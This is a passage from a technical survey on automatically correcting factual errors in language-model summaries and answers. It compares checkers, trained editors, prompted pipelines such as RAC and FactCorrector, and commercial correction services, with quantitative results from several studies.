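A general language model, GPT-4o-mini, resisted these tricks much better but relied partly on its own knowledge. The researchers gave it Wikipedia articles altered to contain false claims. In 3.1% of cases, it scored a true statement that the article didn't support above a false statement that the article supported. With unaltered articles, it preferred the unsupported statement in 0.2% of cases. A checker like this may let an editor add true claims that are not in the source.

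A checker's training data can cause a different weakness. Adams cites a 2019 study in which Falke and colleagues used entailment models to re-rank several summaries of the same article. Models trained on pairs of single sentences did not transfer well to comparing a summary with a whole document. Giving the checker less text helps. In the clinicians' data, the average correlation across many measures was 0.46 when they compared each summary sentence with only one or two closely matched source sentences, and 0.09 when they compared it with as much of the notes as they could process.

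### False alarms over added detail

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) examined 900 answers to questions with short reference answers. Because the references were short, they did not support many true details. Human annotators labelled an answer as hallucinated only if it contradicted the reference or contained a false detail. An entailment model that required support from the reference disagreed with them on 474 answers, and 468 of these were false alarms. When the researchers removed the extra detail from answers, the false-positive rate under an instruction to check for support fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

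These are false alarms only if the goal is to find false statements, which is not what a corrector is for. But a corrector can get real false alarms in the same way if the aligned context leaves out the sentence that supports a detail.

Two strong models in the study also applied the same instruction differently. When told to look for claims the reference did not support, GPT-5.4 produced 381 false alarms and Claude Opus 4.7 produced 84. When the instruction allowed true additions, the numbers fell to 76 and 54. Claude Opus 4.7 may have been judging truth under both instructions, which would make it less suitable than GPT-5.4 for checking support. The study did not include human labels for support, so it cannot settle this.

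### How accurate are current checkers?

The best systems on LLM-AggreFact have a balanced accuracy of about 79.5%, but Hobbs and Hinson point out that two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can make different errors. This matters a lot when a system has several candidates. The table compares two invented checkers with a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, again assuming that 40% of candidates are supported and all sentences are equally hard.

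| | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| Supported candidates accepted | 90% | 69% |
| Unsupported candidates accepted | 31% | 10% |
| Supported edit, from one candidate | 36% | 28% |
| Supported edit, from ten candidates | 66% | 81% |
| Bad edit accepted when all ten are unsupported | 98% | 65% |

The strict checker is much better with ten candidates, although the lenient one is better with one. A checker for re-ranking should therefore rarely accept unsupported text, even if it rejects many good candidates. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) measures these two error rates separately for eight language models that judge whether a source supports a statement. Separate rates are more useful for choosing a re-ranking checker than a single accuracy figure.

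Leading models can do better than 79.5% on some tasks. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with human labels of factual consistency about 91% of the time. The human annotators' majority agreement rate was 92%, so the benchmark leaves little room to measure further improvement. The 91% figure is ordinary accuracy on a different task, so it is not directly comparable with the LLM-AggreFact figure.

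Even a checker that was right about 91% of supported candidates and 91% of unsupported ones would make enough errors to be a problem for over-generation. In the running example, 87% of the candidates it accepted would be supported. Given ten unsupported candidates, it would accept at least one 61% of the time.

### Which remedies help?

Evaluating with a different model would have removed the circular scoring in the test by Adams and colleagues, but it does not improve the choice of candidate. Stroebl and colleagues note that they would have missed the errors they found if they had used the same tests to select and score the programs.

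Requiring several checkers to agree can improve the choice if they make different mistakes. Suppose two checkers each accept 90% of supported candidates and 20% of unsupported ones, and their errors are independent. Requiring both to accept a candidate would keep 81% of the supported candidates but only 4% of the unsupported ones. In the running example, 93% of the remaining candidates would be supported, up from 75% with one checker. If the two checkers always made the same mistakes, it would still be 75%.

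*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that real checkers can accept many of the same wrong answers. Of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, a third passed at least six of eight language-model judges. The study also compared a single judgement with a majority vote of nine, drawing a judge at random each time. On MATH-500, the vote accepted slightly more correct answers (95.5% instead of 93.1%) but also more wrong ones (53.4% instead of 50.7%), and the final results barely changed. On GPQA, the vote accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers, and with 64 candidates the final success rate rose by 4.8 points. Voting lowers the ceiling on the success rate when it raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones.

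The evidence from text checking is also mixed. Adams tried all 255 combinations of eight measures on the clinicians' data. The best combination had a correlation of 0.583, only slightly above the 0.564 of the best single measure. Hobbs and Hinson describe a 2026 system by Do Rosario and Atef that sends a claim to a leading model only when a cheaper one is unsure. On 495 claims, this changed the cost more than the accuracy. The two models were about equally accurate but made different errors, so requiring both to accept a claim might help more than choosing which one to use.

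Checking smaller pieces of text is more clearly useful. When Adams scored hospital summaries one sentence at a time instead of all at once, BARTScore's correlation with the clinicians' judgments rose from 0.438 to 0.516. Valjakka and colleagues found that the three best judges disagreed with the human annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more.

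Checking claims one at a time creates many chances for a false alarm. If a summary contains ten supported claims and the checker accepts each with a probability of 0.9, all ten pass only 35% of the time. A system should therefore repair or drop individual claims instead of rejecting the whole text. These checks can also miss errors that depend on context. For example, an old laboratory result may match one note but still mislead because later notes contain a newer result. Every measure in Adams's comparison was poor at detecting missing details.

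A minimum score lets the system refuse all the candidates and either keep the original sentence or drop it. The minimum has to rise with the number of candidates. If the system should accept a bad edit no more than 20% of the time when every candidate is wrong, a single candidate can have a 20% chance of passing. With ten independent candidates, each can have only a 2.2% chance.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* found a similar pattern with a model that checks software fixes. With a single attempt, rejecting fixes that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of solved problems from 32.5% to 25.1%, because when the checker rejected a correct fix, the system had no other fix to use. The study's planning method set no minimum score for one attempt, a lenient minimum for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

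A minimum score helps only if higher-scoring candidates are more likely to be supported. In the earlier example with overrated candidates, raising the minimum to 0.95 would remove every supported candidate and leave only the overrated ones. Other remedies reduce the influence of the highest scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts an estimate of uncertainty from each score, and its accuracy kept rising with larger pools. Khalaf and colleagues favour high-scoring candidates without always choosing the highest. Gui and colleagues limited the number of candidates where labelled data showed a problem. In the six bad combinations, this limit and a softer choice each raised accuracy by 9.2 points, but across all 65 combinations the gains were below one point.

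Most of these settings require human labels. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, using a small labelled sample to choose the number of candidates and the amount of checking came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. The labels also need to be for the current editor's output, because a checker's error rate can rise when a better editor replaces the old one. The same programming tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by a weak model, Vicuna-7B, and 31% of those by GPT-4o.

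Training a checker on text from the right domain does not replace training it on labels. When Adams trained the automatic measures further on summaries written by clinicians, the measures' average correlation with the clinicians' judgements fell from 0.501 to 0.468. The clinicians' summaries copied much less text than the machine-written ones that the measures had to judge. Adams reached 0.564 by training a new measure on machine-written summaries and the averaged scores of several existing measures, but the sample was so small that the improvement could be due to chance.

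The choice of which candidates people label also matters. If the system picks the highest-scoring of ten candidates, half of its choices come from the top 7% of scores. A random sample of 200 candidates would contain only about 14 from that range. Labelling 200 candidates that the system actually chose would give about 100, and would directly measure how often its choices are supported.

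## What other kinds of editor are there, and do trained ones still compete with prompted large models?

The clinical editor learned by undoing artificial errors. Other trained editors fill in masked words, delete unsupported names, or label each error before fixing it. Many newer systems skip this training and prompt a large general-purpose model with the source, the text and instructions.

Small trained editors have come close to prompted large models on errors like those in their training data, but they have done much worse on unfamiliar text.

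### Four ways to train an editor

Suppose a model summarises the library notice as "After a petition from parents, the library will stay open until 5 pm on Saturdays." The notice gives 4 pm and does not mention a petition. The table shows what each kind of editor might produce.

| The editor learns to | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Reverse swapped names and numbers | After a petition from parents, the library will stay open until 4 pm on Saturdays. |
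| Refill masked words | After a vote by the board, the library will stay open until 4 pm on Saturdays. |
| Delete names and numbers that the source lacks | After a petition from parents, the library will stay open on Saturdays. |
| Label errors and edit them | The library will stay open until 4 pm on Saturdays. |

An editor that reverses swaps, like the 2020 corrector trained on rule-based errors, can replace 5 pm because the notice contains the right time. The petition has no correct counterpart to swap in. ReDRESS trained the clinical editor on larger rewrites, which let it drop such details.

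Thorne and Vlachos (2021) used two models, one to mask the words most likely to be wrong and another to fill the gaps using the evidence. This works well when the error is confined to a few words and the first model finds them. But Zhu, Wang and colleagues point out in *CECOR* (2026) that few datasets mark where the errors are, so the masking model learns from weak signals. If it masks the wrong words, the second model cannot fix the error.

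Some errors are also hard to locate. One of Zhu and colleagues' test claims is that José Echegaray had a narrower range of professions than the novelist Graham Swift. Echegaray was an engineer and mathematician, among other things. Every name in the claim is right, and an editor has to combine facts about both men to see that the comparison is wrong.

Fabbri and colleagues (2022) trained an editor to compress a summary by removing names and other entities that do not appear in the source. Deletion is safe in that it adds no new facts, but it cannot replace a wrong detail, such as a closing time, with the right one. The editor also misses every error that does not involve an entity. In *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025) ran this editor on a collection of faulty news summaries, and it left 94% of them unchanged.

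FAVA (2024) labels each error with a type, such as a wrong entity, a contradiction or an unverifiable statement. It then marks the words to delete and insert, so a person can inspect every change. It only labels unverifiable statements, because the source offers no correct version, and software can then remove those statements. It was trained on about 35,000 passages with artificial errors, paired with their corrections. An editor trained this way can attempt both errors in the library sentence, but its success depends on its list of error types and on how closely the artificial errors resemble real ones.

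### Correcting an answer claim by claim

RARR, an early prompted system, wrote questions about a text, searched the web for each one, and revised the text repeatedly as results came in. This takes many searches, and an error in one revision can carry over into the next. *RAC* (Li and Flanigan, 2025) reduces the process to one search and one round of corrections.

1. RAC retrieves documents for the user's question. If the generator already had documents when it wrote the answer, RAC uses the same ones.
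2. It splits the answer into claims.
3. It labels each claim true, false or not mentioned in the documents.
4. It corrects the false claims and keeps the rest.
5. It rewrites the answer to match the corrected list.

In one example, an answer about the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan gave his birth date as 12 March 1976 and his debut as 2003. RAC changed the dates to 20 March 1977 and 2002 and left the surrounding sentences unchanged.

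RAC keeps claims that the documents do not mention, because removing them gave worse results in early experiments. This makes sense when the goal is truth, but an editor meant to keep text faithful to its source would have to remove them. RAC's results are therefore weak evidence of how well it would correct a summary of a hospital stay.

Li and Flanigan tested RAC on biographies, using FActScore, which measures the percentage of claims that agree with the person's Wikipedia article. When the generator had no documents, they skipped step 3 and corrected every claim, because so many were wrong.

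| Generator | No documents | No documents, then RAC | Documents while writing | Documents, then RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.7 | 79.8 | 90.2 | 91.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 93.4 | 93.7 |
| GPT-4o | 90.6 | 94.7 | 92.7 | 92.9 |

RAC helped a great deal when the generator wrote from memory. But the two weaker models did better when they were given the documents before writing than when the documents were used to correct their text afterwards. RAC added little once a generator had the documents. GPT-4o's gain of 0.2 points is well within the margin of error, and its score on LongFact, a set of questions that need long answers, rose only from 82.9 to 83.0.

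Some rival correctors made good answers worse. RARR lowered GPT-3.5's biography score from 93.4 to 85.5 when GPT-3.5 had documents. EVER raised GPT-4o's score from 92.7 to 96.5, so GPT-4o's answers still had errors to correct. However, EVER checks and repairs every sentence separately, which took about 98 times as long as writing the answer, compared with 3.9 times for RAC.

### FactCorrector's graph of claims and evidence

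RAC checks each claim separately, whereas FactCorrector, the IBM system by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, runs in a loop and connects all the claims and evidence in one graph.

1. Split the answer into claims, and replace pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense by itself.
2. Search Google for each claim and keep up to three results.
3. Build the graph and calculate the probability that each claim is true.
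4. Label claims above 0.5 as true, claims below 0.5 as false, and claims at exactly 0.5 as unverified.
5. Give a language model the answer, the false and unverified claims, and the passages connected to the false ones. The model corrects the false claims and leaves out the unverified ones.
6. Measure the new answer's precision, meaning the share of its claims that the evidence supports. If precision has risen, keep the new answer and repeat the loop until it reaches a chosen target. Otherwise, return the previous version.

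Each claim and each passage in the graph is a variable that can be true or false. Claims start with a probability of 0.5, and passages from reliable sources with 0.99. A language model decides whether each passage supports a claim, contradicts it, or does neither, and how likely that relation is. Passages can also support or contradict each other. The probability of any combination *x* of true and false values is

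$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_j f_j(x)$$

where each factor $f_j$ gives a weight to a starting probability or a relation, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. To get the probability of a single claim, the system adds up all the combinations in which the claim is true.

Suppose the claim is that the library closes at 5 pm on Saturdays, and the board's minutes contradict it with a probability of 0.9. In a simple version of the calculation, the combination in which the minutes and the claim are both true gets a weight of 0.1, and every other combination gets 0.9. The claim's probability is then

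$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.9}{(0.99 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 0.9) + (0.99 \times 0.9 + 0.01 \times 0.9)} \approx 0.11$$

Suppose there is also an old web page that gives 5 pm and supports the claim with a probability of 0.7. The claim's probability rises to 0.14 if the page has a reliability of 0.5, or to 0.22 if the page is as reliable as the minutes. The claim counts as false either way, but the language model that rewrites the answer receives both passages. If no passage bears on the claim, its probability stays at 0.5, which is why 0.5 means unverified.

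The calculation itself takes less than 0.05 seconds. Judging the relations takes most of the computation. Eight claims with three different passages each give 24 passages, so the system must make 8 × 24 = 192 comparisons between claims and passages, and it repeats them for every revision.

### What FactCorrector's tests found

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested FactCorrector with four open models. In each test, they used the same model for the correction and for the assessor that measured precision. They also tested RAC and two plain prompts. With one prompt, the model had to correct the answer from memory, and with the other, it had search results for the question.

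The main test set, VELI5, contains questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Reddit users wrote half of the answers, and a language model wrote the other half to be deliberately false. The table gives the average precision for 200 of these answers.

| Model | Before | FactCorrector | RAC | Prompt, from memory | Prompt, with search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
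| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

FactCorrector raised precision by an average of 0.21, compared with 0.17 for each plain prompt and 0.16 for RAC. In the paper's own significance tests, its lead over the memory prompt was significant for only one of the four models, and so was its lead over the prompt with search results. These results don't support the claim by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues that FactCorrector significantly outperforms every baseline.

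Some of the false answers are also very easy to correct. For example, a large model doesn't need a graph to find the mistake in the answer that Bitcoin's creator stayed anonymous by using his real name and giving interviews.

Part of the rise in precision comes from longer answers. With gpt-oss-120b, the average answer grew from 8 claims to 15. Multiplying these averages by the share of unsupported claims gives roughly 3.0 unsupported claims per answer before correction and 2.4 after, so most of the improvement came from adding supported claims. With Mixtral, the number of unsupported claims fell further, from about 2.4 to 1.1.

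Search results mattered more for 183 biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. Correcting from memory lowered gpt-oss-120b's precision from 0.56 to 0.33, while FactCorrector raised it to 0.75 and the prompt with search results to 0.79. This fits a point in the survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) that the value of revision depends on what information the second pass has that the first lacked.

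The third test used 200 answers by Llama-3.3-70B to questions from AskHistorians, a Reddit forum about history. Precision started at about 0.89 according to two of the four models, and FactCorrector's gains were close to zero. The other correctors lowered precision in 12 of 16 tests. FactCorrector avoided this at least partly because it rejects any revision that scores worse than the original.

The four models started from the same AskHistorians answers, but their estimates of the original precision ranged from 0.69 to 0.89. That spread is about as large as FactCorrector's average gain on VELI5. The same assessor finds the errors, decides whether to keep a revision, and measures the result, so if it wrongly rejects a true claim, deleting that claim counts as an improvement.

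Another test used 100 true claims, each with one passage that supported it and one that contradicted it, so the right response was to change nothing. FactCorrector preserved the meaning of 87% of the claims with Mixtral, 78% with Granite, 66% with gpt-oss-120b and 60% with Llama. RAC preserved between 73% and 89%. The two plain prompts preserved only 6% to 37%, but the one with search results includes an instruction to report disagreements between sources, so some of its changes followed that instruction.

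The human study is the best evidence on what FactCorrector does to real text, though it covers only 30 answers from VELI5. On average, each answer had 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones.

| Wrong claims | Share | Correct claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 67.4% | Preserved | 60.9% |
| Not fully corrected | 26.4% | Partly preserved | 9.2% |
| Overcorrected | 3.3% | Not preserved | 27.7% |
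| Invalid | 2.9% | Invalid | 2.3% |

For a typical answer, this means that about 1.6 wrong claims are corrected and 1.2 correct claims are lost. A lost claim may only be missing from the new answer, which is less serious than a new error, but precision does not measure omissions. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* recommends also reporting how much of the original answer's supported content remains.

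### Training a small model to imitate the pipeline

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also used VELI5 to train a small editor. They added an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to Granite Guardian, a 5-billion-parameter model. FactCorrector generated the corrections in VELI5, so the adapter learned to imitate its output, presumably including its tendency to drop correct claims. The trained editor needs one model call per answer instead of hundreds.

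This allows a direct comparison between a trained editor and a prompted pipeline. The table gives relative gains in precision. If $S_r$ is the precision of the original answer and $S_c$ that of the correction, the relative gain is

$$G = \frac{2(S_c - S_r)}{S_c + S_r}$$

| Assessor's model | VELI5, pipeline | VELI5, adapter | Biographies, pipeline | Biographies, adapter | AskHistorians, pipeline | AskHistorians, adapter |
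|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.40 | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.28 |

On VELI5, the adapter gained 0.08 to 0.25 and the pipeline gained 0.27 to 0.36. The adapter is the same in every row, so much of the variation in its gains probably comes from the assessor. With Llama as the assessor, the adapter nearly matched the pipeline, even though the adapter is less than a tenth of Llama's size.

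That advantage disappeared on unfamiliar data. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that the adapter generalises reasonably well, because most of its gains across their measures were zero or positive. This seems too generous for precision. The adapter barely improved precision on biographies, where the pipeline did best, and lowered it on AskHistorians according to three of the four models.

### Other trained editors against prompted models

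In *FRED*, Tan, Huang and Wu (2025) trained editors to correct answers about company finances. They followed FAVA's approach and chose error types that suited the subject, including wrong numbers, dates and relations. In one training example, they changed the due date of some bonds from September 2018 to August 2008 and added a sentence about "confidential environmental initiatives" that the source did not mention. The editor had to restore the date and mark the sentence as unverifiable.

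They compared their editors with OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini. Three other models scored the edited text for factual accuracy against the source, and the table shows the average of their scores.

| Editor | General passages (FAVA) | Financial answers |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 36.7 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted | 66.9 | 41.0 |
| o3, prompted | 92.6 | 92.0 |
| Phi-4-mini, trained | 70.0 | 73.7 |
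| Phi-4, trained | 82.9 | 87.3 |

Phi-4, a model with about 14 billion parameters, came close to o3 on the financial answers and scored slightly higher with one of the three scoring models. Training had a clearer advantage over prompting GPT-4.1 mini, which did not improve the financial answers, while even the smaller trained editor improved them greatly.

The trained Phi-4 was better than o3 at finding errors. When deciding whether a financial answer contained an error, it had an F1 score of 97.5, compared with 90.3 for o3. F1 combines the share of faulty answers that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. The test errors came from the same procedure as the training errors, so this advantage could shrink on real mistakes. Tan and colleagues also wrongly describe o3 as another name for GPT-4o, so there is some doubt about which model they ran. They work for Pegasi AI,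 a company that develops such editors.

Zhu and colleagues trained small editors for harder errors, like the one about Echegaray's professions. Their method breaks a true claim into reasoning steps, inserts an error into one step, and turns the steps back into a sentence. They train the editor on pairs of corrupted and true claims, then on naturally occurring false claims. In this second stage, they reward corrections that agree with the evidence, stay close to the original and read well.

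The table gives scores from 0 to 1 on claims from HOVER, a dataset in which checking a claim requires combining several pieces of evidence. Each column uses a different language model as the judge.

| Editor | GPT-4o mini as judge | DeepSeek-V3 as judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Repeated masking and refilling (VENCE) | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
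| Trained 3B model, without rewards | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Trained 3B model, with rewards | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The trained editor beat GPT-4o mini only when the judge was GPT-4o mini itself, which had also supplied the editor's training rewards. With the other judges, the trained editor did about as well or worse. Zhu and colleagues also created the test errors with their own insertion method, which gives their editor an advantage. Still, a model with 3 billion parameters roughly matched a much more general commercial one. The older masking method was barely better than leaving the claims unedited.

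The choice of measure also affects these comparisons. SARI, a common score for edited text, compares an edit's words with those of the original and of a reference correction. On HOVER, leaving the text unchanged scored 63.0, while GPT-4o mini scored at most 58.6, even though all three judges found GPT-4o mini's corrections far better.

Zhu and colleagues' editor, like the IBM adapter, did worse on unfamiliar data. On a set of simpler claims, a 1-billion-parameter version scored 0.67 after training on claims of that kind, but 0.51 after training only on HOVER. GPT-4o mini scored 0.84 with eight examples in its prompt.

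Lee and colleagues used one prompted model as both critic and editor for news summaries. The critic scores each summary from 1 to 5, and the editor rewrites any that scores below 5, for up to five rounds. The two roles run in separate sessions because the model changed far fewer of the faulty summaries in a shared session. The table compares the results with those of trained editors on DeFacto, a collection of faulty summaries that people have corrected.

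| Editor | QAFactEval | DAE |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 1.922 | 0.704 |
| Trained to delete entities | 2.052 | 0.712 |
| T0, trained on human corrections | 2.250 | 0.833 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, prompted | 2.331 | 0.778 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 2.667 | 0.856 |
| Human correction | 2.550 | 0.905 |

QAFactEval generates questions from a summary and checks whether the source gives the same answers, while DAE tests entailment. On both measures, the largest prompted model scored higher than the editor trained on human corrections, but Mixtral beat that editor on only one. Llama also scored higher than the human corrections on QAFactEval, which is a reason to be cautious about small differences.

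Lee and colleagues report an "editing success rate" of up to 98.8%, but this counts every faulty summary that the editor changed, whether or not the change fixed anything. Factuality scores did rise, however, and kept rising after the first round. Most summaries passed the critic's check within four rounds. All the summaries came from older systems, so the study does not show how well the method would correct the subtler mistakes of large models.

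In one of its experiments, asking the editor to find the faulty words before rewriting helped, even though it often picked the wrong ones. Giving it the words that people had marked as faulty brought no clear further improvement. Lee and colleagues suggest that thinking about the error matters more than locating it exactly. Another possible explanation is that the editor rewrites much more than the words it picks out.

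### Correction services

Companies already sell correction as a service. Microsoft announced a preview of its correction feature on 24 September 2024 in *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations*, a blog post by the user katelynrothney. Microsoft's documentation, *Groundedness detection*, still labels the feature a preview. A customer sends the text and its sources, chooses a medical or general setting, and specifies whether the text is a summary or an answer to a question. Microsoft has tuned the service for English only.

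Microsoft's examples are simple contradictions. In one, the patient is Kevin in the summary but Jane in the source. In another, a customer asks for the current interest rate and a chatbot answers 5%, but the source gives 4.5% "as of July 2024". The expected correction, "The interest rate is 4.5%", fixes the number but drops the date, so a customer could take an old rate for the current one.

Vectara's service makes as few edits as it can and returns the text unchanged if it finds no errors. Suleman Kazi of Vectara explained in VentureBeat's *Beyond detection* that the full system combines a model that generates text, one that detects hallucinations and one that corrects them. If the service finds no support for anything in the text, it returns an empty text with an explanation, so a customer's software has to handle empty answers.

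An example in Vectara's *Correct Hallucinations API Definition* shows how hard it is to correct a summary using only its source. The summary dates the Treaty of Versailles to 1920 and lists France, Britain, Italy and Japan as the main negotiators. The source gives the date as 28 June 1919 and mentions only the United States' role. The corrected version has the right year and replaces Japan with the United States. It still lists France, Britain and Italy, which is accurate but not supported by the source.

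Vectara released an open benchmark for correction alongside the service, but neither its announcement nor Microsoft's documentation gives accuracy figures. A buyer would therefore have to test both services on its own documents, and should count the correct statements each service removes as well as the errors it fixes.

### Choosing an editor

A prompted large model given the source is the sensible starting point for most uses. It needs no training data, handles unfamiliar text better than a trained editor, and improves whenever the user switches to a newer model. The strongest prompted model in these comparisons, o3, dates from 2025, so today's best models probably have a larger lead over the trained editors than the tables show. Because FactCorrector has only a small advantage over plain prompts, it also makes sense to try a single prompt before building a pipeline that makes hundreds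 of calls.

A small trained editor makes sense when a company must correct a very large number of similar texts. Each correction is cheap, but the company has to pay to create the training data and to retrain the editor when the texts change. Tan and colleagues' financial editor improved when they increased the training set from 8,000 to 36,000 examples, so a good editor may need a lot of data.

Privacy can matter more than a difference in accuracy. A hospital can run a small editor on its own computers, but to use a commercial service it would have to send out both the summary and the patient's notes. FactCorrector, as tested, also sends a search query to Google for every claim. A hospital could search its own records instead of the web and run an open model locally, but it would need the hardware to run a large model.

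Using the generator as its own editor saves effort, but *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) warns that a model may repeat its original mistake when it checks its own work. Using a different model reduces this risk, and a small one trained to find errors may be enough. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the trained Phi-4 was better at finding errors, while o3 was usually better at fixing them. A sensible design would therefore use the small model to pick out the sentences that need correcting and send only those to the large one.

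## When does correction remove errors, and when does it add them?

An editor that fixes unsupported claims will also damage some supported ones. Which effect is larger depends partly on how good the text was to begin with. Suppose a share *w* of the claims are wrong, the editor fixes a share *r* of those, and it damages a share *d* of the claims that were right. Correction then reduces the number of wrong claims only if

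$$w\,r > (1-w)\,d \qquad \text{or, rearranged,} \qquad w > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

In the human study of FactCorrector, the editor fixed 67% of the wrong claims and lost 28% of the correct ones. At those rates, correction fixes more claims than it loses only if more than 29% of the claims are wrong. About 34% were wrong in the test answers, so FactCorrector fixed slightly more claims than it lost. It barely improved the AskHistorians answers, which were much better to start with.

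The condition assumes that damaging a correct claim is as bad as leaving an error unfixed. If the harms differ, *d* has to be multiplied by the harm of damaging a claim relative to that of leaving an error. Losing a correct detail from a news summary may matter less than leaving in a false one, but turning a correct drug dose into a wrong one may matter more.

### Three repairs of the same answers

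Mulakkayala and colleagues show how much supported text a corrector can remove along with the errors. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the unsupported passages by hand. A detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers as likely to contain errors. A second model, the verifier, then gave 3,014 of the 7,926 claims in those answers a support probability below 0.5. Each of the three repairs handled these claims differently.

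Three language models from different families judged the results. The table shows how much text each repair kept and the share of answers in which each judge still found unsupported text. Some figures are calculated from the differences the paper reports.

| Repair | Text kept | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete the claim | 64.3% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
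| Copy a source fragment, or else delete | 74.8% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewrite, or else copy or delete | 80.1% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

The repairs ranked in the same order under all three judges. Deletion removed the most errors and kept the least text, and rewriting did the opposite. The size of the effect varied widely, from a 39-point drop in the error rate with Qwen as judge to a 4-point drop with Gemma, which flagged nearly everything. Even before any repair, the judges flagged 74% to 98% of the answers that people had marked as clean, so the order is more believable than any of the percentages.

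This measure also favors deletion, because an answer counts as faulty if a judge flags any part of it, and a shorter answer has fewer parts to flag. Mulakkayala and colleagues point out that a system can score arbitrarily well on such a measure by deleting more.

The amount of text kept doesn't measure quality either. One restaurant description contained the unsupported claim "The ambiance is classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements." Rewriting shortened it to "The ambiance is classy and casual." Copying replaced it with a sentence from the source about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming". The new sentence is supported but doesn't describe the ambiance, and the study still counts it as kept text.

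The repairs removed so much because the verifier flagged many supported claims. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 of the claims to the human annotations. The verifier flagged 1,035 of the 1,206 unsupported claims among them (a recall of 0.858), but also 1,549 of the 5,715 supported ones (27%). Its precision was only 0.401, so deletion removed about three supported claims for every two unsupported ones. Deletion is worthwhile at that rate only if losing a supported claim does less than two-thirds of the harm of keeping an unsupported one.

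The pipeline edited 83.5% of the 176 answers that annotators had marked as clean. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each edited answer. Some of these edits may have removed errors that the annotators missed, but we can't tell how many from this study.

### How correct claims became wrong

Rewriting a claim can do more harm than deleting it, which only leaves the claim out. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) found this by following individual claims through correction in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*.

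GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about four European heart guidelines from memory. GPT-4.1-mini split each answer into claims and compared each claim with five retrieved guideline passages. If it labeled a claim as contradicted by a passage, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answer, for up to three rounds. Unlike the RAGTruth verifier, GPT-4.1-mini did not flag claims that the passages didn't mention. The experiment ran each question three times under each of four retrieval settings, producing 1,920 final answers.

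The researchers then examined all 606 flags from the first round by hand, and a clinician reviewed every claim they labelled a true hallucination. Only 284 of the flags, or 47%, were true hallucinations. The checker had wrongly flagged 235 claims that agreed with the guideline. Another 50 were correct according to some other source, and 37 followed a different version of the guideline.

The 606 flags cover 160 distinct claims. The table shows what happened to the two largest groups.

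| Outcome | Wrong claims (59) | Right claims flagged by mistake (75) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the end | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Turned into an error, or a different error | 4 | 15 |
| Kept as it was | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Varied between runs or settings | 2 | 5 |

Correction fixed 38 wrong claims and turned 15 right ones into errors. These new errors usually came from the checker rather than from poor writing by the editor. When the checker flags a correct claim, the editor has no good way to respond. Suppose an answer correctly gives the library's Saturday closing time as 4 pm, but the checker compares it with a passage about weekdays and flags it. The editor can wrongly change the time to the weekday one. It can write that the library "closes in the afternoon", which is true but less useful. Or it can keep the sentence, which the checker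 will flag again in the next round.

The checker still flagged 76 claims in the final answers, of which 27 were right and 49 were wrong. Correction had introduced 17 (35%) of the wrong claims, and the editor had failed to fix another 26. The other six were three claims from a different guideline version and three new errors.

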